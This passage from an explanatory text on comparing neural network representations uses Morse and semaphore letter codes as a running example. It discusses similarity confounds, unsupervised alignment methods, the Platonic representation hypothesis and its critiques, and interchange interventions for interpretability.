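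They then produced the mimic effect in image networks. One network learned to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. For a second network, they added a single pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended only on the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the first network. The second network's accuracy dropped to about chance when they removed the pixel, so it had learned to use only the pixel. On photographs with the pixel, its distances matched those of the first network almost as well as another normally trained network's would. When the pixel positions did not match the first network's distances, the match between the two networks was much weaker.

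The researchers did something similar with recordings from monkeys. They took 3,200 images in eight categories that other scientists had shown to macaques, and added a small white patch in positions chosen to match the distances between responses in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as one trained on the ordinary images.

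Such carefully placed pixels may be unlikely to occur by accident, so Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment without using brain data to choose the positions. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other and far from those for inanimate ones, and put the pixels for faces closer together than those for bodies. This was enough to match human brain recordings as well as a normally trained network did, whereas random positions gave a significantly lower score. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so many features of ordinary photographs could have the same effect. The experiments do not show that such confounds caused any particular published result.

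If someone photographed the signal flags for the letters on a rack in alphabetical order, each flag's position in the picture would follow the alphabet. A network that used only this position would match the alphabetical model misleadingly well.

Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on more varied items, manipulating suspected confounds directly, and combining several methods, including CKA. But CKA would not help with the pixel, because it also depends only on how the items are arranged. They see more promise in model matrices that each represent a specific hypothesis.

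### What survives a change of symbols

Two networks can also do the same computation with very different distances between letters. *Invariants for Neural Automata* (Uria-Albizuri, Carmantini and colleagues, 2023) examines networks built to run programs on strings of symbols. Each symbol is assigned a digit, and the network uses these digits to store a string as a number. With J = 0, K = 1 and L = 2, the string KJK becomes 1/3 + 0/9 + 1/27 = 10/27. With J = 2, K = 0 and L = 1, it becomes 6/27. The choice of digits is arbitrary, and the program works equally well with either assignment once its rules are adjusted to match.

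Uria-Albizuri and colleagues worked out which measurements of the network don't depend on this choice. They used a string's pattern of equality, which records only which positions hold the same symbol. KJK and LKL have the same pattern, since the first and last symbols match and the middle one differs. A measurement stays the same under every recoding if and only if it gives the same value to all strings with the same pattern.

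They tested this on a network of 72 units that checked the grammar of a simple sentence in six states. A measurement based on patterns of equality had the same value at every step under two different assignments of digits. The units' average activation, which researchers have used to model electrical signals from the brain, did not always match between the two assignments.

Comparing distances between letters fails in the same way. Assigning the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to J, K, L and M puts the letters in a row in alphabetical order, while assigning them to K, M, J and L produces the last row of the table above, where the correlation is −0.80. Every recoding preserves whether two single letters are the same, but nothing else about the pair. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently. For example, a program that counts along the alphabet could store the order in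 its rules, even if the letters' positions followed no order.

### Two codes in one network

Within one network, a perfect match between the Morse and flag matrices rules out separate clusters with unrelated arrangements, but it can't distinguish shared clusters from shared structure. If the codes share clusters, each letter lies in the same place for both, so the matrices have to match. The correlation is 1 whether the letters form a row, a staircase or a random scatter. (In an exact tetrahedron, all the distances are equal, so the only variation left is noise.) The correlation is also 1 if the letters form two parallel rows, one for each code, even though the codes' clusters are then separate.

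The distance from the Morse K to the flag K is close to zero if the two codes share clusters, and equals the gap between the rows if they form parallel rows. But to test whether the arrangement reflects a letter's role, the experimenter needs a model of that role, such as the number of steps between letters. If Z leads back to A, the model should count steps the shorter way round, so that A and Z are one step apart.

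The experimenter also needs a model for each surface feature that might produce the same pattern. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* describes a vision study that did this with separate matrices for contrast, colour, spatial frequency (how fine a pattern is) and orientation. The researchers chose 256 images for which these matrices were almost uncorrelated, so a match with one matrix was unlikely to be due to another feature.

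Real codes don't allow this. In semaphore, most neighbouring letters are one flag movement apart. If one matrix records which letters are neighbours and another which are one movement apart, their correlation is 0.44. The experimenter therefore has to remove the surface model's contribution, which a partial correlation does:

*r*(*D*, *R* | *S*) = [*r*(*D*, *R*) − *r*(*D*, *S*) × *r*(*R*, *S*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*D*, *S*)²) × (1 − *r*(*R*, *S*)²)].

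Here *D* is the measured matrix, *R* the role model and *S* the surface model. Suppose *D* has a correlation of 0.90 with the arm positions and 0.40 with alphabetical neighbours. The partial correlation with alphabetical neighbours, controlling for arm positions, is only 0.01, so the 0.40 is little evidence for alphabetical order. If the correlation with alphabetical neighbours were 0.60 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.52, and the arm positions could not explain it.

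Moving one letter changes 25 of the 325 distances, so the experimenter can't treat them as independent when judging whether such a value could be luck. A better check is to shuffle the letters in the role model thousands of times and see how often a random order does as well.

Semaphore can still affect the distances between flags when the experimenter tests only the flags. If a network learns both codes and they share clusters, the arm positions can determine where the clusters lie, and the flag for L will then lie near the flag for M even though the two flags share no colour. The experimenter therefore has to include the surface models of every code the network has learned, even when measuring distances in only one.

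## Matching two codes without a dictionary

To compare distances, the experimenter has to know in advance which Morse signal and which flag stand for the same letter. If a letter's role is enough to identify it, the experimenter could instead work out the pairing from the relations within each code. Codebreakers have done this for more than a thousand years, and researchers now try something similar with the vectors inside neural networks.

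### Frequency analysis

A substitution cipher replaces each letter of a text with the same sign every time and leaves the order unchanged. English text in signal flags is a substitution cipher for anyone who doesn't know the flags. In the ninth century, the Arab mathematician Al-Kindi worked out how to break such ciphers by counting how often each sign appears and comparing the counts with those of letters in ordinary text.

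Suppose a codebreaker has an English text of 100,000 letters written in signal flags. One flag makes up about 12.7% of the text, well ahead of the rest, so it is almost certainly E. The next two make up about 9.1% and 8.2%, which suggests T and A. In a text of only 1,000 letters this order would be unreliable, since A would outnumber T about a quarter of the time if each letter were an independent draw. The codebreaker can check the order by looking at double letters, because TT is one of the most common in English and AA is very rare. Once the codebreaker has identified T, the flag that most often follows it is H.

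The rare letters J, X and Q each make up between 0.1% and 0.2% of English text, so their individual frequencies barely distinguish them. But U follows almost every Q, while several different vowels follow J. If the same flag nearly always follows a particular rare flag, the codebreaker has found both Q and U.

The whole task fits in one formula. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of letter pairs in ordinary English that consist of letter *i* followed by letter *j*, and let *q* be the same table for the flags. The codebreaker wants the matching π of letters to flags that minimises

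Σ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *q*π(*i*)π(*j*))².

Frequency analysis doesn't use the colours of the flags, so it shows that letters have roles in English that are specific enough to identify them. But it works only for relations that are present in the text. Someone who has broken the cipher can put the flags in alphabetical order only because they already knew the alphabet.

### Matching by distances

With neural networks, distances between vectors can replace pair counts. Suppose one network has learned only from English text in Morse and another only from English text in flags. Their units don't correspond, so the experimenter compares only distances within each network.

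1. Calculate the distance matrices, *X* for the Morse signals and *Y* for the flags.
2. For a possible matching π, calculate the cost Σ (*X*ᵢⱼ − *Y*π(*i*)π(*j*))².
3. Find the matching with the lowest cost.
4. Only then look up the letters and count how many pairs are right.

The lowest cost is a version of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. The general definition also allows partial matches, such as an item split equally between two partners. In *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) applied the distance to languages and emphasised that it depends on relations between items rather than on their positions.

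For example, suppose the Morse network places J at 0, K at 1 and L at 3 on a line, so J and K are 1 apart, K and L are 2 apart, and J and L are 3 apart. In the flag network, the yellow and blue flag (K) is 1 from the flag with a white band (J) and 2 from the flag with quarters (L), and those two are 3 apart. Of the six possible matchings, the correct one gives a sum of squared differences between corresponding distances of 0, counting each pair once, and the others give 2, 2, 6, 6 and 8.

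If L were at 2 instead of 3 in both networks, swapping J and L would leave all the distances unchanged, so the method could not distinguish the alphabet from its reverse. Any other symmetry in an arrangement also produces a tie. Real vectors are never exactly symmetric, so a computer will still return a single best matching, but which one it returns will depend on noise. Matching by distances can therefore fail even when two codes have exactly the same clusters, if those clusters lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which are all the same distance apart.

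Matching two codes without labels is also harder than correlating their distance tables. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compared the similarities among 93 colours for people, the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and simple colour models such as RGB. The similarities for people with typical colour vision correlated reasonably well with those in the colour models, but unlabelled matching between them failed. This may be partly because hues lie roughly on a circle, which makes the structure nearly symmetric.

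### Words in two languages

The first well-known successes were in translation. A word embedding is a vector that a program learns for each word from the words that occur near it. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) built dictionaries from embeddings learned separately in each language, without using any translated words or sentences. In their adversarial method, one program is trained to distinguish transformed vectors of the first language from vectors of the second, while another is trained to transform the first language's vectors so that they can't be distinguished. They reported that this method outperformed methods that start from a dictionary for some pairs of languages, and that it also worked well for English with Russian and with Chinese.

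Some of the same researchers then used the method to build a translation system. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample et al., 2017) reports that the method's dictionaries were 84.48% accurate for French and English and 77.29% for German and English, about as good as those from a leading method that used known translations.

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) showed that matching without a dictionary worked much worse for some languages with many word forms, when the two languages' texts covered different subjects, and when their embeddings came from different algorithms. The last two conditions matter most here because they can change the relations between words while the languages stay the same. A measure of similarity between the two languages' networks of related words predicted success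 almost perfectly. The method was more reliable when it started from words spelled the same in both languages, but those words serve as a small dictionary.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* that existing methods had an accuracy of 0% for many distant language pairs, such as English and Japanese. These methods start with a rough matching and improve it step by step. Li and colleagues concluded that the rough matching was too poor for these steps to improve. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that two languages have no structure in common, because the method may have failed only because of where it started.

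### Concepts and whole texts

The number of items greatly affects how hard two codes are to match. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, found that systems of concepts from text, images and audio contain a strong signal for matching them without labels, but that matching becomes difficult with very few concepts.

This is because the number of distances grows faster than the number of bits needed to identify the right matching. Four letters have 24 possible matchings, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and there are six distances to supply that information. For 26 letters, it takes about 88 bits and there are 325 distances. The number of distances per bit rises from 1.3 to 3.7. Roads and Love also found that a third system strengthened the alignment. Adding semaphore might similarly help match Morse with flags,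 as long as its errors differed from theirs.

A method called vec2vec translates embeddings of whole texts from one model into those of another. As Jha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, one small network *A*₁ converts the first model's vector into a common form, a shared network *T* processes it, and another small network *B*₂ converts the result into a vector for the second model. The translation of a vector *x* is

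*F*₁(*x*) = *B*₂(*T*(*A*₁(*x*))).

Training vec2vec has two main aims. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started, and an adversary should be unable to identify from the common form which model a vector came from. The round trip isn't enough by itself, because a translator could turn J into M on the way out and M into J on the way back, returning every letter correctly even though the translation was wrong. The adversary can detect this swap only if it changes the arrangement, so symmetry is a difficulty for vec2vec too. Both models also take text as input, so the task is more like matching two readers of one code than matching Morse with flags.

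### Images and words

Images and words are closer to the case of two codes. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. For each class of object, such as cats or ships, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs and a language model's vectors for several phrases. They then matched the classes using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

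Ten classes can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. A random matching gets 10% of the classes right on average. Most models did better, and the best results were 80% on one set of photographs and 100% on another. Both came from DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, so its agreement with the language model could not have come from training on pairs of images and text.

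Larger sets are harder for two reasons. The first is that the best matching is harder to find. In a comparison of methods on ten classes, two that stopped at a fairly good matching had accuracies of 33.5% and 38.0%, while those that always found the best matching had 100%. With more classes, checking every matching becomes impossible. Schnaus and colleagues developed a search method that could prove it had found the best matching for up to 40 classes on the problems they tried, so it might work for an alphabet.

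The other reason is that the distances agree less well. On larger problems, the researchers used the correct pairing to select classes whose distances were similar in both kinds of model, then matched the classes without using the pairing. Accuracy was high for small sets and dropped as the sets grew. This shows that some sets can be matched well, but not that an arbitrary set of 40 classes would match.

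They also sorted photographs without any labels by dividing images of ten classes into clusters and matching the clusters' centres with words. The best combination of models classified 51.1% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The more of the correct image-caption pairs Schnaus and colleagues shuffled, the less similar the distances among images were to the distances among captions. The same happened with untrained image networks and even with raw pixels, although the similarity was lower to begin with. They suggest that photographs of related things often have similar colours, such as the green landscape behind farm animals, and that untrained networks roughly preserve the distances between images. This is a much weaker result than a successful match, but some of the relations that images share with words are already present in the pixels, before any training.

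### The Platonic representation hypothesis

To explain why networks trained so differently have similar distances, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained models "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of one world, and as models become larger and learn more tasks, fewer ways of representing that world suit all the tasks.

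Huh and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events. Each event has exactly one observation in each medium. Some training methods teach a model to tell observations that occur close together from observations that do not. Under certain conditions, the best such model gives two observations vectors whose product equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information,

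PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

which is high when *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance would predict. For example, U makes up 2.8% of English letters but nearly all the letters after Q. If one counts only the next letter, the PMI of Q and U is about log₂(1/0.028), or 5.2 bits. Because the observations are one-to-one, these values are the same in every medium, and so every model should end up with the same similarities.

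The codes for letters satisfy this assumption much better than photographs and captions do, because an English text has exactly the same PMI values in Morse as in flags. In effect, the argument uses frequency analysis to make a prediction about networks. It doesn't apply to networks that only name isolated signals, since their inputs don't show which letters occur together.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers measured how often models agree about nearest neighbours. For each of *n* items, they found the *k* nearest items in both models and calculated the share that the two lists have in common:

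score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ₖ(*i*) ∩ *N*′ₖ(*i*)| / *k*.

If the two letters nearest to K are J and L in one network and J and M in the other, K contributes ½. The experiment used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, with *k* = 10. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the structure unexplained. They also acknowledge that some information exists in only one medium; a photograph, for example, can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech.

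### How much of the agreement is chance

Two models can look similar for reasons unrelated to what they represent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons, both of which grow with model size. Measures such as CKA are biased upward when vectors have many dimensions. Models with more layers also provide more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, which gives 900 chances for a high score.

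Their correction is to shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times, using the same shuffle for all layers, and to record the best score each time. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

max [(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

If τ is 0.95, a raw score of 0.96 becomes 0.20. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85.

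They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or even the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. The evidence for global convergence now seems much weaker, though a correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) takes the stricter view that the link between performance and similarity holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure.

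### Whether the neighbours are close enough

With only 1,024 items, an image's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If a collection contains only two photographs of cars, a vision model and a language model will both pair them. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues therefore repeated the test with much larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). Given millions of images, the vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model might match its caption to one about the same make of car, so the two models would disagree even though both matches are sensible.

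| Items to choose neighbours from | Agreement on the 10 nearest | Agreement on the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself had not failed. Agreement between images and text also remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They extend this conclusion to Gröger and colleagues' result, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, which is not very local.

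Longer captions only partly closed the gap. On a standard set of photographs, agreement between the two kinds of model stopped improving once captions had 100 to 250 words. It reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which gives most weight to broad differences, but only 51% to 58% when measured by the ranks of all the distances.

The trend with performance has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that newer ones no longer followed the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

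The size of the collection matters less for letters, because an experimenter can add more photographs of the K flag but not more letters. The extra examples would differ in details such as the wind in a photograph or the speed of a Morse sender, which nobody expects to match across codes. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement falls when one image has several captions or one caption has several images, which is a closer parallel to the case of letters. An experimenter can avoid this problem by averaging all the examples of each letter.

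### Distances or connections

Gröger and colleagues compared local neighbours with global distances, so their two measures differed both in scale and in whether the size of distances counted. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. For a global measure that ignores the size of distances, it uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. If J, K, L and M lie in a row in that order, the tree consists of the links J–K, K–L and L–M, however uneven the spacing. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

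After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than expected on both nearest neighbours and trees, and this agreement generally grew with model size. The researchers then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the scores fell to 39% of their previous level for neighbours and 35% for trees. A stricter requirement has to lower the scores, but their growth with model size also became weaker, which is more informative.

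You and colleagues conclude that models share connections at both scales, but share distances much less. However, the tree is partly a local measure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. This may be one reason the two scores correlated at 0.968 across pairs of models. The objection about sample size also applies to this experiment, which used 1,024 items.

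A method that matches codes by requiring distances to agree could fail to match two networks that both have the letters in alphabetical order but space them differently. Matching the trees instead would find the order, but it would not identify which end is A.

### Roles or shared statistics

If two networks can be matched without common labels or paired examples, their similarity must come from the data they learned from. This removes a doubt about Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, where five common labels could have produced much of the agreement. The argument doesn't apply to image models trained on captions, such as CLIP, because their training already connected images with words.

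Matching can also succeed because the two codes share surface features. Suppose Morse and another code both gave their shortest signals to the most common letters. Two networks that represented only signal duration would then arrange the letters in similar ways, and an experimenter could match many of them correctly even if neither network had learned anything about English. Applying the same matching method to the raw signals and to untrained networks would show how much of the success comes from these shared features.

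A philosophical objection leads to the same difficulty. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how states vary together can't solve the disjunction problem. If a state responds to K's and also to something that usually accompanies K's, these measures don't settle whether it represents K, the accompaniment, or either one. The paper recommends examining how a model uses its states in a task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different media have similar structure, but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, but a distribution isn't a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on it.

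An experimenter can find out which letter statistics matter by also training both networks on text whose letters have been shuffled. E is still the most common letter in the shuffled text, but U no longer reliably follows Q. If a matching succeeds with ordinary text and fails with shuffled text, it must depend on which letters occur together. Even then, both networks might place Q near U without either using that distance to predict the next letter.

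## Changing internal states to see what the network uses

A network can contain a pattern that doesn't affect its answers. Suppose one number in a layer is 1 for A, 2 for B and so on up to 26 for Z, in both Morse and flags, but every weight leading from that number to the next layer is zero. A probe trained on Morse would find alphabetical order in that number and transfer perfectly to flags, but changing the number would never change an answer. Probes, distances and matchings measure how a network's states vary with its inputs. An experimenter has to change the states to find out which ones produce the answers.

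### Interchange interventions

The usual method is to copy part of the network's internal state from one run into another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call the input to the first run the source and the input to the second the base.

1. Run the network on the source, such as a semaphore L, and record the activation vector at one layer.
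2. Run it on the base, such as a Morse K, up to the same layer.
3. Replace part of the base's vector with the same part of the source's vector.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the experimenter copies part of a model's internal state from one input and inserts it while the model processes another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes sentences about landmarks. If the model places the Colosseum in Paris after part of its state is copied from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, that part matters for recalling where landmarks are.

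To interpret such results, the experimenter needs a prediction for each swap. In the theory of causal abstraction, the prediction comes from a small algorithm that the network might be carrying out. For the next-letter task, the algorithm could identify the letter, store it in a variable *V*, ignore the code, and output the letter after *V*. If *V* comes from an L, the output is M, whatever the base was. The algorithm *A* is an abstraction of the network *N* if every intervention has matching effects in both:

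τ(*N* after intervention *I*, on input *x*) = *A* after intervention τ(*I*), on input τ(*x*),

where τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening and then translating has to give the same result as translating and then intervening. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann's condition for a good map has the same form.

Few networks meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that patching scores are averages over a chosen population of tests. If nine out of ten swaps were between two Morse signals, a network that shared nothing between codes could still score 90%.

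### Finding the part to swap

The part that carries the letter need not be a particular group of numbers in the vector. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. The input (1, 1) gives the hidden numbers 0.60 and 1.28, and (0, 1) gives −0.34 and 0.94.

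Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true". But copying the first hidden number gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". If the experimenter first rotates the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, their coordinates are the original inputs. Copying the first coordinate and rotating the result forward again gives 0.08, which is "true". The network stores the two inputs separately, but in directions that don't line up with its units.

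Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. If *h* is the base's vector and *g* the source's, the patched vector is

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹[*PRg* + (*I* − *P*)*Rh*],

where *R* is a rotation, *I* is the identity matrix, and *P* keeps a chosen number of coordinates and sets the others to zero. For a single direction *v* of length 1, this becomes *h*′ = *h* + (*v*·*g* − *v*·*h*)*v*. The search freezes the network and adjusts only *R*, so that the patched network becomes more likely to give the algorithm's answers. The experimenter has to choose how many coordinates to swap, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too.

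Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a task about relations. A network received two pairs of objects and had to say whether the pairs had the same relation, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In a network with 16 units per layer, the effects of swaps in the first hidden layer agreed perfectly with an algorithm that first judges each pair and then compares the judgments. The best alignment with groups of unrotated units reached only 0.73, compared with 0.50 for guessing. These results are the best of three runs and were scored on the data used to find the rotation, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

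They then checked whether the state for "the first pair is equal" stored the objects themselves. In a second search, they looked for a part of that state that carried the first object's identity, and it scored 0.51, about chance. The result was the opposite in a language model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Swapping its apparent entailment state worked perfectly, but the state split almost perfectly into one part for each word (0.97 to 0.98). In a network that judges whether two letters are neighbours in the alphabet, the same check could distinguish a state for "neighbours" from a state that only holds K and L for a later layer to look up.

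### Moving a letter from semaphore into Morse

Suppose a network receives a letter in Morse or semaphore and answers with the next letter. The base is a Morse K, which normally gets the answer L, and the source is a semaphore L. If the experimenter replaces the layer's whole vector for the base with the one from the source, and the K has no other route to the output, the later layers process only the semaphore L and answer M. This happens even if the two codes have separate clusters, so the swap is informative only if part of the base's state stays in place.

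The experimenter should therefore look for the letter component using only Morse signals, then use the same component, without further training, for the semaphore source. If the network outputs M, its later layers can use a letter from semaphore as if it came from Morse, which is evidence that the two codes share a state. If each letter in each code has its own axis, the semaphore L has only zeros on the Morse axes. The swap then deletes the K without replacing it, so there is no reason to expect the network to output M.

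Two parallel rows also predict M, because the swapped component is then the position along the row, and swapping it doesn't change the code. In that case, the codes share a component but have separate clusters. Shared clusters predict M regardless of how they are arranged, so this test can't show that the arrangement of the letters matters.

L is a poor choice of source because its predicted answer is only one letter away from the network's normal answer, and a small disturbance might produce it. A semaphore Q, with the prediction R, is safer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends control swaps with unrelated states and tests on inputs not used to develop the hypothesis.

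A failed swap is harder to interpret. The network may store the letter in two places, so the unswapped copy still produces the answer L. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the measured effect of a patch is the sum of the component's own effect and an interaction effect. If these have opposite signs, an important component can appear to do nothing. Before concluding that two codes share nothing, the experimenter should at least confirm that swaps between two Morse letters work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes a similar check on groups of inputs to a language model. It treats low accuracy between groups as a sign of group-specific states, and uses swaps within a group to verify that the method can detect an effect.

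### Adding a Morse step to a semaphore letter

To test the arrangement, the experimenter can move a relation between codes instead of a letter. Average the vectors for many Morse K's, do the same for many Morse L's, and subtract:

*s* = *h̄*(L) − *h̄*(K).

Then add *s* to the vector for a semaphore M and have the network name the letter.

If J, K, L, M and N lie in a row at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step from K to L is 1. Adding it to M's position gives 4, so the network answers N. If the clusters are shared but all equally far apart, each letter might have its own axis. The new vector then has 1 on the axes for M and L, −1 on the axis for K and 0 on the axis for N. The network might answer M or L, but nothing in the vector favors N, so shared clusters alone are not enough to predict N.

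| Arrangement | Next letter for a Morse K after receiving the letter component of a semaphore L | Name of a semaphore M after adding the Morse step from K to L |
|---|---|---|
| Separate and unrelated | No clear answer | M or L |
| Two parallel rows | M | N |
| Shared, all equally far apart | M | M or L |
| One row | M | N |

The N could come from semaphore itself, because the left-flag movement that turns K into L also turns M into N. A network that arranged its shared clusters by arm position would therefore pass. Starting from the semaphore I would be better, because one movement of the left flag leads to K, while the next letter of the alphabet is J.

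If the letters lie on a circle, with A following Z, adding a fixed step works only near the letters it was taken from. X is directly opposite K, where the alphabet runs in the reverse direction, so adding the K-to-L step to X gives roughly W instead of Y. The experimenter would have to learn a rotation in Morse and apply it to semaphore.

An answer of N also doesn't show that the network ever takes this step itself, because a network that only names letters could have its internal states for them arranged in a row too. To test whether a network uses the step, the experimenter has to study one that works out the next letter and check whether its layers apply the same step to a letter in either code.

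### Changing the word or the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with languages in place of codes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, they asked whether a language model has one internal state for a concept such as "book" or a different one in each language. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

Each prompt contained five example translations followed by a word to translate. In one pair, the source prompt had the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the target prompt had the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. They averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts with different words.

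| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle layers, the swap changed the output language but not the concept. Dumas and colleagues infer that the model determines the language before the concept. To change the concept alone, they copied vectors at the end of the word to be translated, in a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then produced the Chinese word for "book" when the copying started at any layer from 0 to 15.

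Both results could still arise if each concept had a different state in each language, with a separate route for translating between every two languages. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for one concept over five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept part *z*(*C*) and a language part *z*(ℓ), the average is

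*z*(*C*) + (1/5) Σ *z*(ℓᵢ),

which keeps the concept part intact. If concept and language are entangled, the average should be a confusing mixture. In fact, the correct Chinese word became more likely than with a single source prompt. Averaging over different example words for one pair of languages brought no such gain. The improvement from averaging over languages also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

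This is good evidence against states that only a language-specific route can use, but weaker evidence that the states for different languages coincide. In the layer that puts a Morse K at (1, 0) and a flag K at (0, 1), the average is (½, ½), and an output that adds the two numbers still gives it a score of 1 for K. Averages can therefore work even when the languages form separate clusters, as long as later layers treat the clusters alike. The experiment also swaps whole concepts, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the position of "book" relative to other concepts.

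Dumas and colleagues drew their words from a list of 200 that are easy to picture, and they caution that complex or culturally specific concepts might behave differently. The order in which the concept and the language enter also depends on the task. They report that Fierro and colleagues (2025), who studied how multilingual models recall facts, found the two entering at different layers but in the opposite order. That study also found that much of the process was independent of language.

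### Swaps that work through unused directions

Makelov and colleagues show that a swap can change the answer in the predicted way even though the network doesn't normally use the direction involved. Suppose two numbers in a layer are *a* and *b*. For K, *a* is 0, and for L it is 1, but later layers ignore it. The other number, *b*, is 0 for every letter, but if something raised it, the network would answer as though the letter were L. K therefore lies at (0, 0) and L at (1, 0). An experimenter who searches for a direction that changes the answer might find the diagonal,

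*v* = (1, 1)/√2.

Swapping along *v* from L into K moves K from (0, 0) to (½, ½). This sets *b* to ½, a value that no letter produces, and the answer changes. The swap activates *b* through the difference in *a*, which makes it look as though *v* carries the letter.

Distributed alignment search can find such directions in real language models. Makelov and colleagues used a task in which a sentence mentions two people and the model has to name the one who receives something. The search found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer played a negligible role in the task. They found a similar effect when models recalled facts. Feed-forward layers are especially prone to this effect because many directions in their hidden units don't affect their output.

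They don't conclude that swaps are useless. In the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also summarises a reply from Wu and colleagues, who argue that an intervention may legitimately involve directions that later layers ignore. That seems right in general, but it doesn't help with the example above. An experimenter can check such cases by removing the ignored part of *v* and repeating the swap. In the example above, this leaves only *b*, where K and L don't differ, so the effect disappears.

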